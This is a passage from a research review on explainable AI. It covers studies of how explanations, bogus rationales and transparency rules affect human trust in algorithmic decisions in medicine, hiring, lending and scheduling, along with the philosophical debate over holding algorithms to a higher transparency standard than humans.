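The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* report three further experiments, with about 200 people each, on how much explanation people think decision-makers owe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed, for example, that the judge (or the algorithm) should have to explain exactly how it weighted the information. The last column gives the effect size d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

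| Decision | Human | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| Hiring | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosis | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

People demanded more of algorithms than of humans in all three cases, but their average demands on humans were also above the scale's midpoint of 4. This is compatible with the holiday-request experiment, in which a missing explanation counted against a human but not against a machine. Someone can believe that algorithms' decisions should be explained and still take more offence when a manager gives no explanation. The three experiments did not measure how well people felt they understood the decision-maker, so they don't show that the illusion causes the extra demand.

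Another supplementary experiment did link people's sense of understanding a decision to their trust in it. Its 300 participants imagined applying for a job and failing the video screening, then rated how much they would trust the decision.

| Decider | Felt understanding | Trust in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after listing differences | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

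In a statistical analysis, differences in how well people felt they understood the recruiter and the algorithm accounted for 0.44 points of the 1.18-point trust gap between them, or a little over a third. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a correlation between two ratings that people gave one after the other. Thinking about how different a recruiter is might also lower trust in other ways, for example by making the recruiter seem less sympathetic. The illusion of understanding humans therefore plausibly contributes to distrust of algorithms, but it is probably not the main cause.

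### How one diagram closed the gap

If people trust algorithms less partly because they feel they don't understand them, a short explanation of how an algorithm works might increase trust. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, tested this in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. They first found that people overestimate how well they understand the way a doctor examines skin scans for cancer. After trying to explain it, people lowered their rating of their understanding from 5.08 to 4.52. For an algorithm, the rating fell only from 3.99 to 3.83.

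In two of the experiments, some participants also saw a diagram of how the doctor or algorithm reaches a diagnosis. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes a diagram based on four features of a mole: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another diagram showed a photograph of a mole going to an algorithm, which compared it with a library of harmless and cancerous moles and classified it as low or high risk.

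In one experiment, the diagram raised felt understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71, but felt understanding of the doctor only from 5.31 to 5.79. The gap in willingness to use the two services fell from 0.57 points to 0.01. In the other experiment, the gap in understanding shrank and was no longer significant, but people were still 0.58 points less willing to use the algorithm, down from 1.08. Some people evidently had reasons to avoid the algorithm that were unrelated to understanding it.

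The algorithm's diagram may have worked because it showed people a process they could imagine carrying out themselves. They could already picture a doctor looking at a mole and noticing an irregular edge, so they learned little from the doctor's diagram. They had no similar picture of the algorithm until they saw its diagram. Cadario and colleagues did not test this explanation against others, but it fits the evidence on projection.

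They also ran a field test with Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One version read, "Our algorithm checks if skin moles are cancerous moles." The other explained that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on the first version 3.29% of the time and the second 6.36% of the time. This shows that the effect also occurs outside questionnaires, although people may have clicked out of curiosity more than trust. The test included no advertisement for a human doctor, so it can't show whether the added detail narrowed a gap between the algorithm and a doctor.

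This doesn't mean people understood the algorithm. A rating of 5.71 out of 7 is high for someone who has looked at one diagram. The four features don't show how the algorithm measures asymmetry, how much weight it gives to colour, or which kinds of skin it gets wrong. A patient deciding whether to believe a particular result would need to know at least the last of these.

People may not need to read an explanation to feel that they understand. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation was available gave people an illusory sense of understanding an algorithm. They attribute this to a feeling of empowerment and warn that it can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes a similar tendency for people to feel they know whatever a search engine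 or an AI could easily tell them. An "explain this decision" button could therefore make a loan officer more confident even if the officer never presses it.

### Robots in the hospital pharmacy

A later Chinese study helps check these findings because it measured knowledge as well as the feeling of understanding. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) studied robots that mix drugs for intravenous drips. They told 200 hospital patients that the robots performed about as well as pharmacists and cost nothing extra. All but 13 chose the pharmacists.

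In a follow-up experiment, 130 online participants imagined needing a drip. Those whose drugs came from a pharmacist rated their understanding of the process at 5.24 out of 7, and those whose drugs came from a robot at 4.41. They also answered three multiple-choice questions, including one on how many times the pharmacist or robot checks the prescription. The average scores were 1.14 and 0.95 out of 3, which is not a significant difference. Each question had three options, so someone guessing at random would average 1. The pharmacist group apparently knew no more about these details than the robot group, despite feeling that they understood the process better, and neither group did detectably better than chance. But the questions were narrow (one was about the share of the drug left behind as residue), so people could fail them and still have a fair idea of the general procedure.

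When Gong and colleagues asked another 130 people to explain the process, the rating for the pharmacist fell from 5.65 to 4.51, while the rating for the robot stayed at about 3.3. Judges and doctors showed the same pattern, but the pharmacist kept a lead of more than a point, whereas explaining had almost eliminated the judge's lead. Participants may really have known more about pharmacists, or the task may have exposed only part of the illusion.

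In a final experiment with 200 people, reading a consent form that described the process raised felt understanding of the robot from 3.72 to 5.19. The rise for the pharmacist, from 5.06 to 5.56, was not significant. Gong and colleagues conclude that informed consent improves trust in the robot, but they infer this from the statistical relationship between understanding and trust and do not report trust separately for those who read the form and those who did not. The result for understanding agrees closely with the skin cancer experiments, even though mixing drugs involves much less judgment than making a diagnosis.

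### The dispute over a double standard

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that if people accept unexplained human decisions partly because they overestimate how well they understand them, laws that require explanations only for algorithmic decisions may repeat that mistake. They also warn that strict transparency rules could keep out algorithms that decide more accurately than people.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that regulators hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, because the reasons people give for their decisions don't reveal the mental process behind them. A judge can list the factors that counted towards a sentence and how much each one mattered, but nobody can inspect how the judge's brain arrived at those weights, and people are often mistaken about their own motives. Courts still accept such reasons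 because they are enough to justify the decision and to let someone challenge it.

Zerilli and colleagues place these reasons at one of three levels of explanation distinguished by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain behaviour physically, through matter and forces; by design, through how the parts of a system work together; or through beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. Saying that a woman stays home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house is an explanation of the third kind. Officials explain their decisions this way, and no one expects them to describe what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithmic decisions should be explained at a similar level, for example by showing how much each factor counted, as feature attributions already do, or what would have changed the outcome, as counterfactuals do.

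Zerilli and colleagues see a drawback in asking AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than people can. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords proposed that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain them, even if this delays the use of some systems. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people making decisions in the same fields could not meet that standard either. They think the level of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides.

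They use this principle to answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that in both cases the larger impact calls for more transparency because the stakes are higher. Another objection is that an algorithm can't be fired or fined for a bad decision. They answer that people need such penalties because their motives can lead them astray, whereas a machine has no such motives. Their one exception is that if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, it might be reasonable to hold it to a higher standard to get the best out of it.

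In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend the double standard. They start from the premise, which Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Engineers can usually examine an algorithm's design far more easily than anyone can examine a brain, and can change it if they find a fault. People are therefore more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides, and algorithms should be held to a higher standard of transparency because they can feasibly meet it.

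Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability system a wrong reading of the plane's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. In terms of beliefs and goals, one could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That is a coherent reason, but it omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design depended so heavily on a single sensor.

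Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every algorithm has reasons that people could recognise. They imagine an image classifier that takes in 1,200 values describing the colours of pixels and combines some of them into a feature such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

The classifier might use this number to detect dogs very accurately, even though the number doesn't correspond to anything a person would call an ear or a tail. An explanation tool could offer a readable approximation, but no one could check whether it matched what the classifier had computed. They call such systems proper black boxes and think a description of the design is the only reliable explanation of them.

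The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they have different readers in mind. An applicant contesting a refused loan can use the fact that debt counted heavily, but would get little from a description of the model's architecture. An inspector who suspects that the model fails for a whole group of applicants needs access to the design and the data. Zerilli and colleagues make a good case about the letter to the applicant, while the Boeing example concerns the inspector's needs. That example also involves a malfunction, so it is less relevant to systems that work as intended.

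Even if human and AI decisions were equally opaque to the applicant, the demand for transparency could still be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the double standard argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and that, if so, it is a mistake to think AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second. Humans and machines could both be too opaque, and the participants who wanted judges and recruiters to explain themselves seem to have thought that humans, at least, should explain their decisions more than they do now.

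Giving a reason can also affect how a person decides later. An official who tells one applicant that their debt is too high may feel bound to treat the next applicant with the same debt the same way. When a separate tool explains an AI model's decision afterward, the explanation doesn't constrain the model's later decisions. If a person does feel bound by a stated reason, that reason is worth more than a machine's, even if it poorly explained the first decision.

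Surveys suggest that the public wants something from both sides of the dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should mirror human reasoning, reports that participants often preferred an AI that reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would, the kind of decision-maker people can most easily project onto. When asked in more detail about self-driving cars and the allocation of donor kidneys, over half also rated truthful explanations of the AI's actual decision process as essential or very desirable. A plausible justification in human terms would satisfy the wish for human-like reasoning but not the wish for a truthful explanation.

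## When an explanation lowers trust in the system

One diagram of how an algorithm checks moles made people much more willing to use it. Most explanations have a smaller effect, and some reduce trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of just under 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. If half the people in an experiment saw an explanation, a correlation of that size would mean that a random person who saw it would report more trust than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the explanation made no difference. The paper describes the relationship as moderate in its abstract and weak in its main text. Weak seems more accurate, since explainability accounts for only about 4% of the differences in trust.

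The results also varied a lot between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Explanations therefore probably raise trust much more than average in some settings, and have no effect on it or lower it in others.

Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the average is weak evidence about whether people followed the advice. Few of the studies involved generative AI, so the average is also weak evidence about the written rationales that language models now produce. It also doesn't distinguish a fall in deserved trust from a fall in undeserved trust.

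### Reasons that look foolish

An explanation can lower trust by giving a reason that makes no sense to the reader. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students watched a program label 40 photographs as cats or dogs. The researchers simulated the program to control its accuracy, which was 95% for half of the students and 70% for the rest.

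Some students saw only the program's answers. Others also saw red boxes around the parts of each photograph that had supposedly led to the answer. The boxes marked features such as ears, eyes and snouts for one group, and background trees or nondescript patches of fur for another. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and tested them on 14 other people. They revised or dropped any that fewer than 80% of the ratings classed as intended.

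The students could easily tell cats from dogs, so they could see how often the program was wrong. They then predicted whether it would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, students who had seen the senseless boxes rated the program as less accurate than students who had seen no boxes, whether it was right 95% or 70% of the time. The sensible boxes did not raise its perceived accuracy. Each group had about ten students, which may have been too few to detect a small gain, but the loss from the senseless boxes was large.

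Judged by the photographs the students had already seen, this loss of trust was unwarranted, because the program was no less accurate when its reasons looked foolish. But the students were also predicting how it would do on new photographs, where its reasons could matter. The graduate students who learned that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them were right to expect it to fail elsewhere, and a program that recognises cats by the trees behind them might fail in the same way. Still, the new photographs came from the same collection, and 38 correct answers out of 40 are good evidence of how a program will do on similar pictures. The students with the 95% program therefore probably distrusted it too much for this task, although the same distrust would have been sensible if the pictures had come from another source.

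Nourani and colleagues point out that an explanation can look senseless and still be faithful, since a model may in fact rely on patches of fur. A developer could then lose people's trust by showing them the real reason, when drawing boxes around the ears would have kept it, even if the model ignores them.

### Errors that nobody checks

The students could recognise a wrong answer without help, but reviewers often can't. One argument for giving reviewers explanations is that a faulty explanation would alert them to a faulty output. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this in a 2022 experiment, published in 2026 as *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk from 0 to 100. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the scores matched the applicants' true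 suitability, which the researchers had based on the judgments of six graduate students in organisational psychology. The other three were 40 points too low.

Half of the participants also saw a feature attribution, a bar chart showing how five features had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, an applicant's final grade lowered the score a lot and their English skills lowered it somewhat, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

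| Average | Correct scores | Scores 40 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the score | 14.7 | 26.9 |

The wrong scores surprised people and lowered their trust, and people moved further away from the scores. In the researchers' statistical analysis, surprise accounted for all of the fall in trust and a little under half of the extra distance. Participants reported their surprise and trust at the same time, so the analysis can't prove that one caused the other.

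This loss of trust was an improvement because the algorithm was wrong, but it didn't go far enough. Moving 27 points from a score that is 40 points too low still leaves an applicant at least 13 points short, on average. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the low score served as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjusted too little.

The charts did not make the wrong scores more surprising or lower trust any further. People who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but they stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw no chart. The effect was small, roughly 3 points judging by the correlation the researchers report. For correct scores, the charts made little difference. The researchers had predicted that explanations would expose the errors. They found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs repeating.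 The finding does not seem to depend on inexperience, since the results held when the researchers took account of who had worked as a recruiter, as about 40% of participants had.

One possible reason is that people take any explanation as evidence of a good system, whatever it contains. Hunsicker and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which convey no information but can affect trust about as much as real ones. This would also explain why people lost trust in the wolf classifier but not in the hiring algorithm after seeing its charts. A highlighted patch of snow looks wrong at a glance, but people have to go back to the CV to see that a bar for English skills is wrong.

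### When more detail reduces trust

The outcome itself can also make an affected person distrustful. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded each other's essays. A statistical algorithm, much simpler than today's AI systems, adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Learners also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected.

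Kizilcec randomly gave learners one of three messages. The first stated only the final grade. The second added a short paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for biased graders. The third contained the same paragraph, the original grades from each peer, and the adjustments that led to the final grade. Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table shows their average answer on a scale from 0 to 6.

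| Message | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, the paragraph about the procedure raised trust by 0.7 points, but the additional grades lowered it by more than that. Kizilcec concludes that an interface should offer some transparency but not too much, and that learners who got the grade they expected were indifferent to the explanation. But their average trust was about half a point lower with the paragraph than without it. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only about 17 learners in each cell of the table, but it helped close the gap between satisfied and disappointed learners.

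Learners, most of them presumably not statisticians, read in the paragraph that the method used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Technical language therefore doesn't always put people off, at least when it comes with an assurance that the procedure corrects for unfairness.

Kizilcec suggests two reasons why the extra grades lowered trust. The grades may have confused learners, who reported understanding the system less well when they saw them. They may also have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result. In the university class that inspired the experiment, students with harsh markers calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades side by side.

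Learners may also have found something worth objecting to, such as a generous grade that the algorithm had marked down. Kizilcec did not measure whether the final grades were right, so we can't tell whether the loss of trust was harmful. Earlier research had found that adjustments of this kind made peer grades about 30% more accurate, so the algorithm probably deserved some trust on average. But the trust that the paragraph created was no better founded than the distrust that followed, because learners with only the paragraph had to accept that the correction worked, while the individual grades gave them some means of checking.

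Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, found a similar pattern with 573 people and two more serious decisions: which patients to treat first and which offenders were likely to reoffend. Participants judged an AI system that gave either no explanation or an opaque, simple or detailed explanation. The opaque explanation lowered both trust and understanding. The simple explanation had stronger effects on both than the detailed one. The researchers had not expected this and discuss it as a case of information overload.

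None of the explanations changed how fair people thought the system was. They thought the reoffending system was less fair than the medical one regardless of the explanation. In the German study of refusal letters, by contrast, even an empty reference to the regulations made an automated decision seem slightly fairer. The German participants read about a particular person's refusal, which may have made a missing reason more noticeable.

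The participants were judging the explanations, not catching errors, so their lower trust after a detailed explanation could be either good or bad. If the system worked well, the detail reduced trust that it deserved, but if it worked badly, the simple explanation may have left out what people needed in order to notice. A designer who chose the simple version because it scored higher on a trust questionnaire would be assuming that the system was good.

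### Readers with their own answer

When people can work out an answer themselves, they weigh an AI's explanation against their own reasoning. This is common in text classification, where readers can usually form their own opinion of a passage. In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner summarise an experiment of this kind that they published in 2020, before today's language models. Transparency did not always increase trust, and often did not help people recognise the AI's mistakes. People made up to six times as many errors by following wrong predictions as by ignoring correct ones.

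Trusting the system less would have helped those people only if the extra distrust fell on its incorrect predictions. For example, suppose an AI chooses between two answers and gets 80 out of 100 cases right. A reader rejects 2 of the 80 correct answers and accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The reader gets 86 cases right, and six times as many of their errors come from following the AI as from ignoring it. If an off-putting explanation then makes them reject a random tenth of the answers they would have accepted, they lose about 8 correct answers and avoid about 1 mistake, so their score falls to about 79. A general loss of trust in a fairly accurate system therefore makes decisions less accurate, even for someone whose errors come mostly from over-reliance.

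People lose nothing by distrusting a system that is no better than a coin toss. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, built such a system to test what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest songs had come first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions, which were wrong half the time, and could change their answers.

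Half of the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. To produce it, the researchers picked a line of the song's lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation. According to one explanation, an Austrian song would win because a line about having thought it was already too late suggested "determination and perseverance".

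Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. More people in the group with explanations also thought the AI was very unlikely to pick the next contest winner. Yet that group reported slightly more trust in the system, with a median questionnaire score of −0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. On average, both groups followed the AI in 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Before seeing any explanation, the group with explanations had also spent longer on the songs and got more of them right (70% compared with 63%), so they may have kept their answers because they had thought harder about them. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that bogus explanations make people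 trust an AI less.

Ignoring this AI was the right policy, since participants did better on their own. But few of them seem to have noticed the flaws in its explanations. Of the 23 who commented on plausibility, ten called the explanations plausible, and another five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information. Nobody remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, which the system could not have used because it was trained only on names, countries and lyrics. Participants preferred their own judgment, which happened to be better. The same preference would have led to more mistakes if the AI had been right nine times out of ten.

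One participant did notice that the explanations were individually plausible but contradicted each other. Spillner and colleagues cite research by Wang and Yin, who found that people can also lose trust when an update to a model changes its explanations, because the new ones conflict with what they had come to believe about the model. People may therefore trust a model less after an update that made it more accurate.

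### People who know about AI

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI, and found that both groups trusted numbers too readily. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in what they displayed as they went.

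One robot gave reasons for its moves in ordinary sentences. Another only announced each move. The third displayed its Q-values, which estimate how useful each possible action would be in the current situation. The program picks the action with the highest value, so the numbers show which action it rated highest, but not what about the boulders or the lava led to that rating.

Participants rated the robots on qualities such as intelligence and how much confidence they inspired. All three robots reached the food by the same route, so their performance gave no reason to think one more capable than another. Both groups still trusted the numbers more than was warranted, though for different reasons, and the people with an AI background were more prone to this. The groups also differed on what makes an explanation humanlike.

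This is a reason not to leave the testing of explanations to the people who build the systems. A developer may find a table of values convincing because its form is familiar. If other readers trust the system less after seeing the table, their reaction could be more reasonable than the developer's. The experiment couldn't test this because the robots never failed, so participants never had a bad system to distrust.

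*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which experience with AI made people more sceptical of written explanations. The 283 participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra support. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the prediction, shown as highlights in the data, a bar chart or a written description.

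When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. They switched more often when it was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%). Written descriptions and bar charts both made switching much more likely, although they contained the same information as the highlights. For people without AI experience, the written description multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 22. For people with AI experience, it multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

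The next table shows how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Ideally, the first column would be close to 100% and the second close to zero.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| No AI experience, written description | 76.7% | 73.3% |
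| AI experience, written description | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

For people without AI experience, the written description was about as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with experience resisted it more in both cases. Their distrust helped when the AI was wrong, roughly halving the rate at which they gave up a correct answer, but hurt when the AI was right.

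The two effects nearly cancel out. The overall switching rates imply that the AI was right in a little under two-thirds of its disagreements with participants. If that share also held for those who read written descriptions, people without AI experience would have ended up with the right answer in about 59 of every 100 disagreements, and experienced people in about 55. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which would have been right in about 64 of every 100.

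The experienced group also seems to have been better at telling good advice from bad when reading the descriptions. The gap between the two columns was 14 percentage points for that group and 3 for the inexperienced group. But with bar charts, experienced people switched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. If experience had taught them how to assess an explanation, it should have helped with both formats. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so either pattern could be due to chance.

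Many participants may not have read the explanations closely enough to assess them. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In that case the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, which gave people little reason to read on. People also spent about twice as long on their final answer when the AI disagreed with them. Those who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to change it, whatever their experience with AI, so some apparent distrust of explanations may be attachment to a decision already made.

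## Whether people ask for explanations and check them

In most experiments on AI explanations, researchers show the explanation to every participant assigned to see it. Real software often puts it behind a button, and an explanation that nobody opens cannot build or correct users' trust. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues let participants decide whether to ask for an explanation.

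Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes the experiment, in which 363 university business students played hosts on a rental site modelled on Airbnb. They learned that similar units had rented for $110 to $170, then chose a price. A human or an AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower price, and the students could ask for an explanation before deciding on a final price. Every recommendation would have raised their expected revenue.

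Only about half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI adviser less often than the human one. Asking had little effect on whether they followed the advice. The direction of the advice mattered more, because students resisted lowering their price, which felt like a loss. They followed the AI somewhat more often than the human, and having an AI adviser could weaken their resistance to a lower price.

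The students followed the AI more but asked it for fewer reasons, so distrust of its advice probably doesn't explain why they didn't ask. Jenkin and colleagues suggest that people think AI is more competent than humans at tasks involving data, but don't expect to understand its explanations. This would fit the holiday-request experiment, in which people did not seem to expect a justification from scheduling software. But students who thought the AI was competent may have felt less need for a reason, whether or not they expected to understand it. The number of students who asked doesn't show which account is right. Practitioners whom the researchers interviewed beforehand raised another possibility, that AI explanations are often poor. If so, people who have read a few may have learned to skip them.

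The finding that asking made little difference is also hard to interpret, because the students chose whether to ask. Suppose students who doubt the advice would follow it 30% of the time without an explanation and 50% with one, while students who trust the advice follow it 50% of the time without asking. If only the doubtful students ask, both groups follow the advice equally often, and the explanations appear to have no effect even though they persuaded some of the doubtful students.

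### Preferring not to know

People may also skip an explanation because they expect to learn something unwelcome from it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. They could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

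Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Their choices depended on the type of bonus they were offered. Participants who received a bonus only if the loan was repaid were more likely to look at the scores, and less likely to look at the explanation, than those who received a fixed bonus. When participants had been told that the explanation could involve race and gender, the repayment-bonus group skipped it about 10 percentage points more often than the fixed-bonus group.

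Reading the explanation could cost these participants money, because those who learned that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-white or female were more likely to override it and approve both loans, which put a repayment bonus at risk. Participants who skipped the explanation could follow the profitable advice without knowing that it was discriminatory, which Chan calls "willful ignorance". As a check, Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In that version, the two pay groups skipped the explanation at almost the same rate.

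This avoidance is different from distrust. These participants seem to have avoided the explanation because it might give the real reason for the score, whereas a loan officer who distrusts an explanation doubts that it does. Making the explanation more faithful would not stop people from avoiding it, and could make them avoid it more.

Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Chan let participants pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. Altiorem's summary, also titled *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the risk score.

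The repayment bonus can't account for most of the skipping, since more than half of participants skipped the explanation and the bonus changed the rate by only about 10 percentage points. A second experiment suggests that people also fail to see how an explanation could help them. Participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

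This information made the explanation more useful, because participants could now discount the high-risk label if the gap had caused it but should still heed it if something else had. Yet they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. This mistake matters for human oversight because reviewers are most useful when they have information the model lacks, and they need the explanation to work out whether that information changes the answer.

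### Looking without checking

People who look at an explanation may still not check it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded where 16 hospital staff looked while they used a prototype scheduling tool. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who regularly planned shifts, and four were nurses. The tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone used the tool both with and without explanations, which were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing".

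| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, 1 to 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Eleven of the 16 participants found the explanations useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But the number of suggestions participants accepted hardly changed, and neither did the trust they reported in the questionnaire. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Three participants did not notice the explanations, which would have weakened any effect.

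Rollwagen and colleagues conclude from the eye tracking that the explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking and served mainly as reassurance. This is plausible, because a planner can verify that a shift is overstaffed only by looking at the plan. But the explanations also added text to the advice panel, so participants would have spent a larger share of their time there even if they had checked just as carefully. Participants looked at the plan for an average of 104 seconds with explanations and 124 seconds without them, and the researchers found no reliable change in the absolute times. The researchers counted how many suggestions participants accepted but didn't assess whether those suggestions were good, so the experiment can't show whether the shift in attention led to worse schedules.

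People can also be wrong about how much an explanation affects them. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) studied experienced professionals doing tasks modelled on intelligence analysts' work. The participants counted particular features in images and texts with the help of a simulated AI that supposedly ran six algorithms. The less explained version showed only the answer the AI had selected. The more explained version showed the results of all six algorithms, with statistical scores that participants could use to choose the best one.

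Participants who received the fuller version said they relied on the AI more, but their answers showed no increase in reliance. Participants who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated output. In a second experiment, Hood let some participants choose which version they received. Those given a choice disliked the AI less and did the task more accurately, whichever version they chose. Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more than getting a fuller explanation.

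One possible reason is that choosing makes people more engaged in the task. Hood cites an earlier experiment in which children solved more anagrams when they could choose the type. If engagement is the reason, a button offering more detail could help even people who decide not to press it. A company also couldn't tell from the number of people pressing the button whether the detail itself was useful.

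### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the benefits of checking against the effort it takes. On this view, over-reliance isn't an unavoidable bias, and people will check an AI's answer if checking is easy enough or the answer matters enough. They describe the idea in words, but a simple version in symbols is that a person checks when

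p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking will catch and correct the error, L is what the person loses if the error goes uncorrected, and c is the effort that checking takes. All four are the person's own estimates, which may be mistaken.

The researchers tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. In some versions it explained its suggestion by highlighting a path through the maze. In others it listed the steps in words ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace for themselves. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

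Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents and checking catches nine errors out of ten. The expected gain from checking is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. If following a highlighted path feels like 3 cents' worth of effort, checking is worthwhile, because 9 > 3. If tracing the written steps feels like 15 cents' worth, it isn't, because 9 < 15. (The effort costs and the value of q are invented.)

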